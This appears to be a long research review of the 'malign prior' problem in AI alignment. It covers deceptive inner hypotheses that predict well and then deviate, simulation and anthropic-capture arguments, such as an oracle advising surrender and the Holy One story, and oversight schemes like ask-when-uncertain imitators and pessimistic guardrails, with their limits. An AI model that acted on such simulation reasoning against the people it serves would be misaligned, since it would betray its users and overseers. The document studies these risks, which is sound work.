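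Later writers tried to extend the preference for speed to these inner searches, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several proposals. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a strong enough preference for both speed and simplicity would favor honest programs over deceptive ones. The *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* accepts that deceptive models use more computation than honest ones, but expects that if developers pushed models to compute less, the models would perform too badly to compete.

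### Induction with a time limit

A designer could also give equal weight to every program of some length N and stop any program that runs for more than T steps, as one participant proposes in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. This procedure is computable and still favours simple programs. A predictor that needs only k bits can be followed by any of 2^(N−k) endings, which it ignores, so it accounts for 2^(−k) of all the programs, the same weight as in the universal prior.

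For the same reason as before, the learner's total loss still exceeds that of any k-bit predictor within the limits by at most k bits. But the guarantee no longer covers predictors that take too long, and a critic in the thread pointed out that these probably include an accurate simulation of our own universe, which requires enormous computation. A limit that excludes simulations of alien worlds would then also exclude the intended model, if that model works by computing our physics.

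The proposer wasn't troubled by this, because most of science outside particle physics consists of finding good approximations, and a learner that found them would predict well. The critic replied that we judge a theory by its own simplicity, not by the simplicity of the approximations we use to work out its consequences. It's also unclear why hypotheses that aren't supposed to describe reality should generalise correctly or have no goals of their own. The critic suspected that the limited search would find a more efficient induction algorithm with a better prior, and use that to make its predictions.

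The proposer doubted that such an inner predictor could be the shortest program that fits, arguing that a general predictor that finds and runs some program will almost never be shorter than that program. The critic answered that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a general method for learning about it. Gaussian elimination is a small example, since the method is much shorter than a list of the solutions it can find.

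The time limit also changes the effect of more data. Without a limit, an exact model of the woman is always available, and the learner gradually gives less weight to reasoners who predict her slightly worse. With a limit, even the best honest model may make slight mistakes. If an inner predictor with goals beats it by a hundredth of a bit per rating, that predictor gains 100 bits over ten thousand ratings. The loss bound doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best predictor within the limits, whatever its goals.

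The choice of reference machine also matters more for a computable learner. Neth points out that universal priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but their computable approximations don't always. A poor choice of machine could therefore lead such a learner to favour the wrong hypotheses indefinitely.

A computable learner may still be impossible to build. There are about 10^30 100-bit programs, and a computer running 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run each of them for one step.

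### What trained neural networks favour

Training a neural network avoids this search by adjusting the network's parameters gradually to improve its predictions. Training has no explicit prior, but it reaches some of the functions that fit the data much more readily than others, which has a similar effect. Christiano, in *Better priors as a safety problem*, argues that this implicit prior is "wrong", and that it makes networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways we wouldn't endorse. He considers the objection that this would handicap aligned and unaligned AI systems alike, but concludes that it is still an alignment problem.

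The resemblance to the universal prior comes largely from weight sharing, the use of the same parameters in many places. A convolutional network, for example, applies one small set of parameters at every position in an image. A short description can therefore control a large computation, much as the few rules of the Game of Life control an entire grid. *Open question* notes that nearly all realistic learning methods have a strong preference for simplicity of this kind. Taylor's post extends the problem with the universal prior to convolutional networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. Christiano told Taylor that networks without weight sharing are probably benign, because every step of a computation then needs its own parameters, so the description of a long simulation would be as long as the simulation itself.

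"Large enough" is a demanding condition. A convolutional network can advance the Game of Life by one tick with about two layers, one to count each cell's neighbours and another to apply the rule. A network with 200 layers could compute about 100 ticks, too few for a civilisation to evolve. Networks that feed their output back in can run for longer, but still not nearly long enough.

The remaining possibility is that agents arise because they are useful for the task, and Steiner warns against treating this as the same problem as agents in the universal prior. In the universal prior, agents appear because a program has enough computing power to run an entire world for long enough to produce them, and their agency is incidental to the program's simplicity. In a network, training would have to favour an agent because planning and pursuing goals improve its results. Evidence about one process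 is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

### Language models as universal predictors

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that predicting the next word approximates Solomonoff's method of prediction. For any text, they construct programs that contain a version of the text compressed by the language model, instructions for how long to decompress it and a random seed for continuing it. The weights of these programs add up to at most the text's probability under the universal prior. Better training shortens the compressed text, which brings the total closer to that limit.

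This connection has little bearing on malign hypotheses. All the programs in Wan and Mei's sum use the trained language model to decompress the text, so the sum leaves out the programs that worry Christiano, which compute an alien world. It can get closer to the universal prior's total without them. Their experiments instead test whether a model classifies texts better when its prompt contains examples that it found difficult. It does, especially if the model is small. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison with Solomonoff induction in its title.

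With suitable data, a network could also learn to imitate a universal predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues to train networks on the output of randomly chosen programs with limited lengths and running times. A perfectly trained network would make the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture of those programs. The running-time limits would exclude any world that takes too long to produce life, but the proposal is to relax them gradually.

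Li and Teng consider a network that is trained well but not perfectly: its expected total log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is at most η bits worse than the ideal. Its additional prediction error, averaged over the sources in the mixture, is then at most of order η. But for a particular source of complexity K, this error can be of order η · 2^K, which is enormous for all but the simplest sources.

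The proof uses openings that are rare in the mixture. For example, a network might predict perfectly except that it guesses at random for 10,000 steps after an opening with a probability of one in a million. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the expected loss is at most 10,000 bits divided by a million, or 0.01 bits, and the training loss hardly changes. But if the real source always begins with that opening, the network makes all 10,000 random guesses.

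This matters for the malign argument because any particular feedback record is also extremely improbable in the mixture. Suppose the record leading up to an important rating has a probability of one in a billion. Malign hypotheses lead the ideal predictor to assign a probability of nearly 1 to the woman giving five stars, while a network unaffected by them assigns only 1%. The network's loss on that rating is about 6.6 bits higher than the ideal predictor's, but this adds less than a hundred-millionth of a bit to its expected training loss. A disastrous prediction where the ideal predictor would be right could add just as little. We therefore can't tell whether a network would copy the deviation just from knowing that it is very close to a universal predictor on average.

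Using the predictions to choose actions makes the problem worse. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers an agent that learns from one pattern of behaviour and then plans its own actions. Planning favours actions whose results the model overestimates, and the training data may contain few examples of those actions. If the agent reaches a situation a thousand times as often as the training data did, the largest possible error can be a thousand times as large. Restricting the agent to computable predictors doesn't remove this penalty, which combines with Li and Teng's penalty for rare sources.

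Suwandi also proves a more useful limit. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the training error is 0.0001 bits, and the agent mostly stays in situations it reaches at most 100 times as often as the training data did. Its estimate of a plan's value is then wrong by at most about 0.06, plus the probability of leaving those situations. For the city that chooses water plans by predicted rating, the model could be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything in the record, even if it is excellent on ordinary plans. Suwandi adds that a low loss on unrelated text doesn't establish the training error the theorem requires, and that the work comparing language models to universal induction doesn't establish it for any deployed system.

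## Whether the learner is making a mistake

A learner that expects simulated reasoners to interfere may be right. If simulated copies of the woman who rates news summaries far outnumber real ones, anyone in the learner's position might reasonably expect to be dealing with a copy. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* explains that Wyeth used to hold roughly this view. The universal prior seemed to Wyeth to be a correct way of forming beliefs, so if it gave simulators substantial weight, we should too, and calling their influence an attack made no sense.

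Wyeth partly gave up this view after conversations at a conference, mainly because of an explanation by Sam Eisenstat. We know that anything reasoning about our universe is part of it. The universal prior doesn't include this assumption, and before any data it doesn't favor hypotheses in which a computer is running the prior. It therefore assigns a low probability to receiving a decision-maker's data. Malign hypotheses assign that data a higher probability because their reasoners target decision-makers.

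Wyeth compares this to an argument for God. Someone who believes that minds are separate from bodies might be astonished to be a thinking person and not a rock. They might conclude that a thinking creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in them, and that they should find out what the creator wants. Wyeth shortens the argument to "I think, therefore God exists." Most of us wouldn't accept it, because we have an ordinary explanation of why there are people, and only people can ask why they aren't rocks.

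But Wyeth adds that the surprise is partly justified for the universal prior, since nobody could run it in our universe. The surprise is unjustified only for the approximations that people could build, and Wyeth leaves open whether the malign prior argument applies to those.

### A towel over the camera

The universal prior is a Cartesian learner: its hypotheses are about its own stream of inputs, not about a world that contains the learner as a physical part. The laws of physics alone can't serve as one of these hypotheses, because they describe fields and particles rather than the learner's inputs. The hypothesis also needs bridge rules that translate the state of the world into those inputs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Kosoy contrasts the elegance of physical theories with the "monstrous" translation from quantum fields to what a camera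 sees.

Kosoy gives an example of the odd beliefs that can result. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI might now consider the theory that the strength of electromagnetism changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this, because the laws of nature don't depend on one camera. But to a Cartesian learner, "all pixels are black" is a very simple event, so the theory takes only a few more bits to describe than ordinary physics.

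If the strange theory needs 20 more bits than ordinary physics, the learner gives it about a millionth of the weight. A learner that described the world from the outside would also have to specify which camera the theory was about, and doing so with bare coordinates takes over 300 bits. Similarly, "the first time fifty ratings in a row are zero" is a simple event in a feedback record, but it would be a bizarre turning point in the history of the universe.

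Kosoy adds that a Cartesian learner can't make sense of theories such as evolution, which explain how a reasoner came to exist. Knowledge of its own origin could remove the surprise that Wyeth describes. A learner that knew engineers had built it to predict ratings wouldn't need an alien civilisation to explain why its data were ratings.

### The Holy One

Kosoy's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* includes a story about a reasoner in this position. You wake up in a chalk circle with no memories, surrounded by seven people in robes. Their leader, El'Azar, calls you the Holy One. They have spent thirty years on a spell to summon you, because creatures from the Abyss are about to break into their world. The spell has given you a strong desire to help whoever summoned you. You are far more intelligent than anyone there, so you soon work out how to save them.

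But you wonder why you are the Holy One and not El'Azar, a milkmaid in some village or a clump of water in the sea. You develop what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what their civilisations tend to want. You can't predict any of those universes in detail, but you can estimate some statistics about them. You find that many contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view, in a part of their universe that is simple to specify.

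The simulation hypothesis explains very well why you are the Holy One, though it hardly helps to explain the laws of the world around you, which are simple anyway. You conclude that the simulators are the ones who really summoned you, estimate what they want and start doing it. In another ending, you predict that the simulators will soon make the world depart from its usual laws.

Kosoy thinks the attack doesn't require running a universal prior, only a preference for simple explanations, a Cartesian point of view and enough reasoning power to work out metacosmology. Any powerful AI needs the preference for simplicity, so Kosoy expects the problem to affect speed priors and neural networks too. Designers might rely on their AI being too weak to work out metacosmology, but that protection would disappear as the AI became more capable. Kosoy concludes that a robust defence probably has to remove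 the Cartesian point of view.

Xu called the universal prior "very strange" and suggested that the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Kosoy thinks Xu is wrong to blame the prior, but Kosoy's argument is informal, and the review leaves a formal analysis for future work. Such an analysis is difficult because the AI has to reason about universes it could never simulate, while standard theories of learning usually assume that the learner can represent the truth exactly.

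### Whether a sensible reasoner would believe it

A commenter replied that people don't behave like the Holy One. We learn to value many things that normally go together, such as helping El'Azar, helping whoever summoned us and saving the world. If an argument suggests that these don't go together, we feel conflicted, and we usually favor the concrete person in front of us over the abstract idea. The commenter was confident that no metacosmological argument could lead them to stab their family. An AI could similarly look for a plan that seemed good in every way, or stop and ask its supervisor.

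Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that simulators would send the whole family to hell unless the stabbing took place, in which case they would revive everyone in heaven. The stabbing would still be counterintuitive, but so is cutting people open in surgery. An AI that stopped to ask about every slight conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated slight conflicts, the malign hypotheses would dominate, because a Cartesian learner assigns them astronomically higher probability than the truth.

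The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument of this kind. Kosoy attributed that to not knowing metacosmology. If the theory explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain, we might become very sure of it.

The commenter asked whether Kosoy would believe the attackers' story after enough study and, if not, why an equally capable AI would. Kosoy answered that the story is convincing only from certain points of view. Simulators have a reason to imitate the Holy One's experiences and little reason to imitate a milkmaid's, so the two could reason equally well and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation. An AI that makes important decisions is in the Holy One's position, while most people affected by those decisions are in the milkmaid's.

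The commenter preferred to train the AI to dislike rethinking its whole picture of the world on such grounds, and to ask for guidance whenever it was tempted to do so. They doubted that programmers would have enough control over an AI's hypotheses to do anything more precise. Kosoy thought such training might be possible but "not trivial".

Kosoy also thinks that a Cartesian learner could discover the outside view. One of its hypotheses could be an agent that reasons about the physical world and tries to predict the learner's inputs. Kosoy suggests that humans may do science similarly, and that the effort this takes might help explain why we took so long to start. But the learner would then rely on an agent inside one of its hypotheses, and that agent could have its own goals.

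Christiano also objected to the reasoning in the story on the grounds that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly, since it could have used them to be that smart. Kosoy answered that the learner only reasons about the simulators and doesn't run them. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it a poor way to learn about the world, because the learner could adopt the simulators' useful insights directly. Kosoy then asked whether this would still be true if the best explanation for the value of a physical constant was that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value. Given such evidence, a learner that thought about simulators would be doing ordinary science.

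### An honest oracle asked about a war

Matolcsi argues that the malign prior argument doesn't need the universal prior. In Matolcsi's story about the neighbouring aliens, humanity's oracle honestly predicts what people will observe if they go to war or give in. The oracle uses an ordinary simulation argument to conclude that it is probably in a simulation, because for every real decision of this importance, simulators could create millions of short simulations that contain only an oracle and its inputs.

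The oracle then concludes that the simulators probably want to influence real oracles that reason this way, so it expects to see a satisfied president if humanity gives in. Matolcsi calls this anthropic capture, in which an AI's predictions come to serve a simulator because the AI believes it is probably a copy that the simulator is running. Yudkowsky's article about distant superintelligences describes a similar process.

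After the oracle recommends giving in, a poor farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why simulators interested only in the oracle would simulate a farmer's life in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument for the farmer, if the farmer existed outside the one sentence the oracle has heard. As with the milkmaid, the farmer and the oracle can both reason correctly from their own situations and reach different conclusions.

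One reader thought the oracle was making an elementary error. Matolcsi replied that most beings in its position really would be in simulations, and that it was honestly reporting what it expected to observe. Another reader called the oracle defective because it performs well in simulated worlds and terribly in any world where the humans are real. Matolcsi's description and this one both fit. If there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, an oracle that always predicts the simulators' intervention is wrong in only one of 1,000,001 cases, but only in that case does its advice affect a real war.

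Matolcsi uses the universal prior only to handle infinite universes. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, in which case "most oracles are simulated" has no clear meaning. The universal prior makes the claim meaningful by giving more weight to universes with shorter descriptions and to moments that take fewer bits to locate. Simulators can then gain weight by living in a simple universe or by putting their simulation somewhere easy to specify, even if they run only one. Matolcsi finds it "very wacky" that a moment should count for more because it is easier to locate, but has no better way to weight moments in an infinite universe.

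This version avoids the disputes about output channels and tiny Turing machines, but it depends on the oracle being able to estimate what possible simulators want. It also assumes that people could build an AI that reports its honest expectations whatever they are, and Matolcsi agrees that current training methods wouldn't produce one. A commenter added that anyone could exploit an AI that took such possibilities seriously, for example by demanding five dollars and threatening to torture simulated people if it refused. Developers would train that weakness out of commercial systems long before they became superhuman. An AI trained to ignore crude threats would be less likely to act on such arguments, but a carefully reasoned estimate of what simulators want might still influence it.

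### Weighting predictions by what is at stake

Matolcsi thinks the users' main mistake was to ask the oracle for a probability. They should have asked for probabilities weighted by the importance of the decision, because far more is at stake in the real universe than in a simulation that takes little compute.

Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. In the real universe, the president would have a 90% chance of approving of going to war and a 20% chance of approving of giving in. In the simulation, the chances are 10% and 90%. The oracle therefore predicts about a 10% chance of approval for war and 90% for giving in. If the real decision matters a million times as much as a simulated one, weighting the chances by importance gives about 90% for war and 20% for giving in. The recommendation changes from giving in to going to war, even though the oracle's beliefs are the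 same.

Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to personal decisions. While writing the post, Matolcsi believed there was a decent chance of being in a short simulation that would end with a thank-you message in the sky, but would have refused a $100 bet that the message would appear, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end. Matolcsi therefore bets almost as if the world were real.

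Simulators could still influence someone who reasoned this way by offering something of real value. Matolcsi considers such deals fair and would like to make them. The oracle in the story instead gave away a large part of humanity's future in return for one good observation.

This remedy requires the users to know what matters. They can weight the outcomes of a war by their own values, but a learner that is still inferring those values from feedback has no agreed standard to use, the difficulty that Kosoy's muman exposed. A learner that only predicts ratings doesn't weight anything by importance, so the designers would have to change what it estimates.

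### Refusing to reward simulators

Simulators have a reason to imitate a learner's data only if doing so will change what the learner does. One commenter on Wyeth's post therefore suggested that malign priors might be a problem of decision theory more than of belief. An agent could refuse to do what simple simulators want. If they can predict the refusal, they have no reason to simulate the agent, and the hypothesis that they are simulating it becomes unlikely.

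Another participant replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and the model comes from its prior. Malign hypotheses don't look malign to the agent, because it holds them as beliefs about how the world works. If it decides that its beliefs are meant to deceive it, that is another belief from the same prior.

The first commenter answered with a sketch that uses logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if the agent's reasoning had a different result. Suppose the agent considers two policies, one that responds to simulators and one that ignores them. If it ignores them, no simulator would have had a motive to simulate it, so the probability that it is in such a simulation is zero. The agent can then choose between the policies by comparing the worlds that each implies.

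The critic asked what it would mean for an agent to ignore its own world model. They proposed dropping the story about a demon and imagining a black box that suddenly predicts a utility of −10^10 for most of the available actions. The agent can't see why the box predicts this, so it can't tell whether the prediction comes from a simulator's threat or an approaching hurricane.

The refusal therefore works only if the agent can recognise that a prediction depends on someone's response to its policy. A learner that only adds up the weights of programs can't do this, and a pure predictor has no policy to choose. Any refusal would have to come from another part of the system that can examine the hypotheses behind a prediction. The commenter who proposed the defence acknowledged that nobody has formalised the decision theory it needs.

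### Putting the learner inside its hypotheses

Some people expect the problem to disappear once learners can properly account for being part of the world. Another reviewer of Xu's post argued that the universal prior's guarantees already rule out lasting malign influence in a computable world, so the danger arises only when the learner's predictions affect what happens. A world that responds to the output of an uncomputable predictor isn't computable, so none of the programs in the prior describes it correctly. The reviewer said people already need to solve this problem for other reasons, and expected a good solution to remove the malign hypotheses too.

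Christiano disagreed, arguing that malign hypotheses can do harm whenever they recognise important decisions on which the learner gets no feedback, even if the learner's predictions affect nothing else. He also thought that a learner based on reflective oracles, which can reason consistently about predictors like themselves, would have the same problem.

In the comments on Taylor's post about making induction benign, Kosoy had suggested a more specific change, which was to let the learner refer to its own source code using few bits. The hypothesis "find the place in this universe where my code is running" would then be much shorter than one that locates the learner by coordinates. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, makes the learner's search for its own code part of a mathematical theory.

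A hypothesis in this theory describes the whole world without giving any inputs a special place. It also includes beliefs about the outputs of computer programs and links these to beliefs about physics. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the learner may not know the result or what will appear on the screen, but it knows the two will match.

These links allow the learner to find itself. Kosoy and Appel consider a world to be running a program if a different output from the program would make the world physically different. The learner can check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by considering the program that consists of its own code with a red room as input. It supposes first that this program outputs "lift the left hand" and then that it outputs "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis describes physically different worlds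 in the two cases, it predicts that the learner will see the red room. If it describes the same world in both, the learner can't be sure that the program is running anywhere. If the two descriptions partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel call this method of finding programs in a world the bridge transform.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for the learner to model exactly. The learner can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the action whose worst outcome across the set is best. In Kosoy's example, a learner sees a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern, but none of its hypotheses about the odd-numbered bits is correct. An ordinary Bayesian learner can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, because its errors on the odd bits distort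 the weights of all its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian learner can make definite predictions about the even bits while leaving the odd ones open.

### What simulators could still do

Taylor had already considered a learner that knows it is a physical object, and found that simulators could still attack it, which Taylor called simulation warfare. Aliens could build many such learners, feed them the same data as ours, and then switch to data of their choosing. If there were a thousand of these for every learner on a real Earth, many theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world imply that ours should expect the aliens' data with a probability of about 99.9%.

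A physicalist learner doesn't reason like this, because it doesn't count its copies. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy explains that the number of copies isn't well defined. An AI running on two servers in different rooms may seem to be two copies, but the number is much less clear if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. In the theory, it matters only whether the world runs the learner's program with a given input, so a trillion reconstructions of Earth would have no advantage over one.

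But a single reconstruction would still matter. If the real woman gives a summary one star and the woman in the aliens' reconstruction gives it five, the learner's program runs in both places, with a different input in each. The learner then has to decide how much weight to give to what happens in each place.

Kosoy says that physicalism removes the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage but doesn't eliminate the hypotheses. By Steiner's rough estimate, dropping the pointer to a human observer shortens the intended model by about 10^8 bits, leaving only the few hundred that describe our universe. If a physicalist learner weights hypotheses roughly as the universal prior does, the malign hypotheses can lead by at most a few hundred bits, and by that much only if their world needs almost no description.

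That would still be far more than the 30 bits Christiano considered tolerable for certain safeguards. Kosoy expects a much smaller gap, and asked Christiano what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis doesn't. If the simulators' world is about as complicated as ours, they may have no advantage. If it is much simpler, they might keep one, since their world would also contain the learner's program and the same inputs. Whether they do depends on how the theory measures simplicity. Kosoy says the article with Appel doesn't explicitly define a simplicity prior, but that constructing one should not be difficult.

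Kosoy also suspects that physicalist learners in the same universe would come to agree. If so, a learner and the woman whose ratings it predicts couldn't reach opposite conclusions about being in a simulation, the way the Holy One and the milkmaid do. But Kosoy had neither proved this nor stated it exactly, and it would help only if both the learner and the woman reasoned in the physicalist way.

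Christiano thought removing the bridge rules would take away only one of the malign hypotheses' advantages, because the simulators would still benefit from aiming only at learners with influence. He expected a complete solution to require an agent that judges its actions by their consequences for everything it values, and uses induction only as a means to that end. Malign hypotheses might dominate such an agent's expectations about its own experiences, but not its view of what is morally valuable. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism is a formal version of this approach, because its agents choose a policy for all the situations they might be in.

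Such an agent still needs to know what is valuable. Christiano warned that it again seems vulnerable, with or without bridge rules, if it defines its goal by applying a universal prior to its experiences, for example to learn what a human wants.

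## Ways to use the predictions safely

Designers who can't keep malign hypotheses out of a prior may still be able to limit the harm from them. The system could check with a person before acting on an uncertain prediction, or reject any plan that is dangerous according to at least one plausible model. Designers have also proposed giving the system no incentive to affect anything outside a sealed room, and having people evaluate the hypotheses directly. Most of these methods work only if the intended model has enough weight for the system to take it into account.

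### Asking when the models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that acts alone only as far as its leading models of the human agree. At every step, the imitator:

1. ranks the models by weight;
2. consults each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it;
3. finds, for each possible action, the lowest probability that any consulted model gives it;
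4. takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses the remaining probability to ask the human to act instead.

Suppose an imitator is copying a system administrator and consults two models. The malign model gives a 99% chance that the administrator will install a program and a 1% chance that they will log out, while the intended model gives 0.1% and 99.9%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it installs the program with a probability of 0.1%, logs out with a probability of 1%, and otherwise asks the administrator. The malign model can make it ask, but can't make it install the program much more often than the administrator would.

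This requires only one accurate model among those consulted. If the administrator would take an action with probability p, the imitator takes it alone with probability at most p. If the imitator leaves the choice to the administrator with probability q, this adds pq to the probability of the action. The total is at most p(1 + q), which is at most twice the administrator's probability of taking the action at that step.

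The protection depends on the accurate model being consulted. If its starting weight is w, the imitator consults it at every step, forever, with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a hundredth of w therefore gives 99% confidence. The paper also limits how often the imitator asks. If there are A possible actions and q is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of q³ over all steps is at most

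A · (24/w + 12) / α³.

A step at which the imitator is certain to ask adds 1 to this sum, and a step at which it asks with 10% probability adds a thousandth. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often.

Under the main theorem, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. The bound is very loose. With two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, it is informative only for events that the human would cause with probability below roughly 10^(−346,000). The small excess risk at each step can accumulate over a long run, and the proof has to allow for the worst case.

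The imitator does far better in the paper's travel agency example. It has about half a million models of the employee who chooses restaurants for clients, and α is 10^(−14). If the models start with equal weights, the formula allows about 10^50 steps at which the imitator is certain to ask. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client ever left. But the wrong models in this example make mistakes all the time, rather than only at an opportune moment, so they soon lose their weight.

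### What a lead of 20 bits does to the number of questions

At the start, an intended model of a million bits has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000), which would make the bound useless. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the human do everything for a while, then using the resulting weights as the starting weights. Ordinary bad models will mostly have dropped out by then, but malign hypotheses will not, so the intended model's new starting weight, w, depends on how much more weight they have than it does.

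If the malign hypotheses have a 20-bit lead over the intended model, the intended model has about a millionth of the weight, and 99% confidence requires an α of about 10^(−8). The table gives the resulting bounds for two possible actions, assuming that all the malign hypotheses rank above the intended model.

| Malign lead (bits) | α for 99% confidence | Most steps at which the imitator is certain to ask, on average |
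|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | about 10^9 |
| 10 | 10^(−5) | about 5 × 10^19 |
| 20 | 10^(−8) | about 6 × 10^31 |
| 30 | 10^(−11) | about 6 × 10^43 |

The bound depends on the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit multiplies it by about 16. The paper calls this a weakness and leaves open whether a better proof could remove it.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's forum post presenting the result, Christiano argued that no proof could entirely remove the need to ask questions. Suppose a million models of equal weight fit the record, only one is honest, and each of the others would deviate at a different moment. The imitator can't identify the honest model, so it has to ask a question at every one of those moments. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to the ratio of malign weight to honest weight. A malign lead of 20 bits is a ratio of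 about a million, so it requires about a million questions.

Cohen agreed with the arithmetic but doubted that the case was realistic. He argued that if one malign model has a million times the weight of the intended model, a single question at the moment it deviates is enough to eliminate it. Many questions are necessary only if there are many malign models and they deviate separately. Christiano replied that if the shortest malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended model, about 2^100 malign models must be shorter than the intended model, because there are about that many ways to add bits to the shortest one. Cohen accepted this.

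They also disagreed about whether the models would spread out their deviations. Doing so would help the models as a group by exhausting the human's patience, but the model that deviates gains nothing, because the imitator asks the human and then discards that model. Cohen therefore saw no reason for any model to go first. Evan Hubinger, another commenter, thought they might coordinate. Christiano pointed out that the designers can allow only a limited number of questions. If the limit is a billion and there are a billion competent malign models, those models should gain at least as much as they could from the billionth-best opportunity to deviate.

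### Kosoy's margin

Kosoy proposed a simpler rule in the same discussion, for a human who always gives the same answer to the same yes-or-no question. The designers need to know an upper limit ε on the total weight of malign hypotheses and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true hypothesis. They discard every hypothesis with weight below δ. The learner then answers on its own if the remaining hypotheses all agree, or if those predicting one answer outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, and otherwise asks the human.

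When one side leads by more than ε, malign hypotheses can't have changed which side is ahead. While the remaining weight is much larger than ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, or about a million for a 20-bit lead.

Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic humans, and expected the number of questions to grow to about (ε/δ)² for humans whose answers vary. A 20-bit lead would then require about a trillion questions. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy, because a malign hypothesis could shift many probabilities slightly without ever being clearly wrong. Christiano also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more, which would make even the simpler rule unusable.

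As Kosoy objected in the discussion of the Holy One, a system that stops at every slight conflict will never get anything done. A large malign lead would cause this by requiring a very low threshold α. Even at 10^(−8), the imitator also considers variants of the leading model with a hard-coded switch that takes up to about 26 bits to describe. There could be tens of millions of these variants, each departing from the leading model at a different moment. With a 200-bit lead, α would have to be about 10^(−62), and the imitator would consider almost any conflicting variant that anyone could write down. Kosoy therefore wants to shrink the lead first, with a physicalist prior, and only then rely on a margin.

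Asking also takes time. If a car's imitator hands over control a second before a crash, the human will probably crash too. Christiano warned that many AI systems might stop to ask at once, which could be dangerous. Hubinger doubted that the method would work with neural networks, because training normally produces one model, not a weighted, ranked list of models. Kosoy suggested training several networks and checking whether they agree, but Hubinger expected networks trained in the same way to make the same mistakes.

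In the city that chooses water plans, asking the panel whenever hypotheses disagree would prevent one of the earlier attacks. If the malign hypotheses predicted 0 for a good plan that would otherwise go unrated, the disagreement would send that plan to the panel. But asking doesn't protect a learner that infers values, because the muman hypothesis and the intended one predict the same behaviour and so never disagree. An imitator doesn't need to tell the two apart, since it only has to act as the person would.

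### Trusting the most pessimistic model

An agent that makes its own plans can use a similar set of leading models to predict the effects of its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that adds models of the world to a set, most probable first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β. The agent judges each plan by the worst result that any model in the set predicts, and it can ask a human mentor to act instead. If the malign hypotheses are 20 bits ahead of the intended model and rank above it, β has to be at least about 0.999999, or the set may never include the intended model.

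Pessimism works badly if the system can't ask for help. In the water example, the malign hypotheses predict 0 for a good plan and 100 for a bad plan, which uses the uncheckable software and which the panel would rate 5. The lowest prediction is 0 for the good plan and 5 for the bad one, so a system that picked the plan with the best worst case would choose the bad plan. If it instead required every model to predict at least 50, it would reject both plans and could refer them to the panel. The malign hypotheses could still block good plans, but they couldn't get their own plan approved.

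Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this kind of veto into a limit on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm must be at least as high as the correct member's, whereas an average could hide that member's warning.

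The mathematical version relies on the general fact that, in Bayesian learning, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is now the accepted chance of failure. A guardrail can therefore consult theories in the same way as the imitator does, with an α smaller than δ times the true theory's starting weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the consulted theories. For a 20-bit malign lead and a 1% chance of failure, α again has to be about 10^(−8).

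The paper also proves a weaker bound that multiplies each theory's estimate of harm by its current weight. The true chance of harm is at most the largest of these products divided by δ times the true theory's starting weight. With a 20-bit lead, this division amounts to multiplying by about 100 million. If a malign theory had nearly all the weight and gave a harmless action a one in a million chance of harm, the bound would rise to about 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

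If every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable and a stronger result holds. But a theory in that setting has to predict the same distribution every time, so the assumption excludes the malign hypotheses that the guardrail would need to stop, which predict well for years and then deviate.

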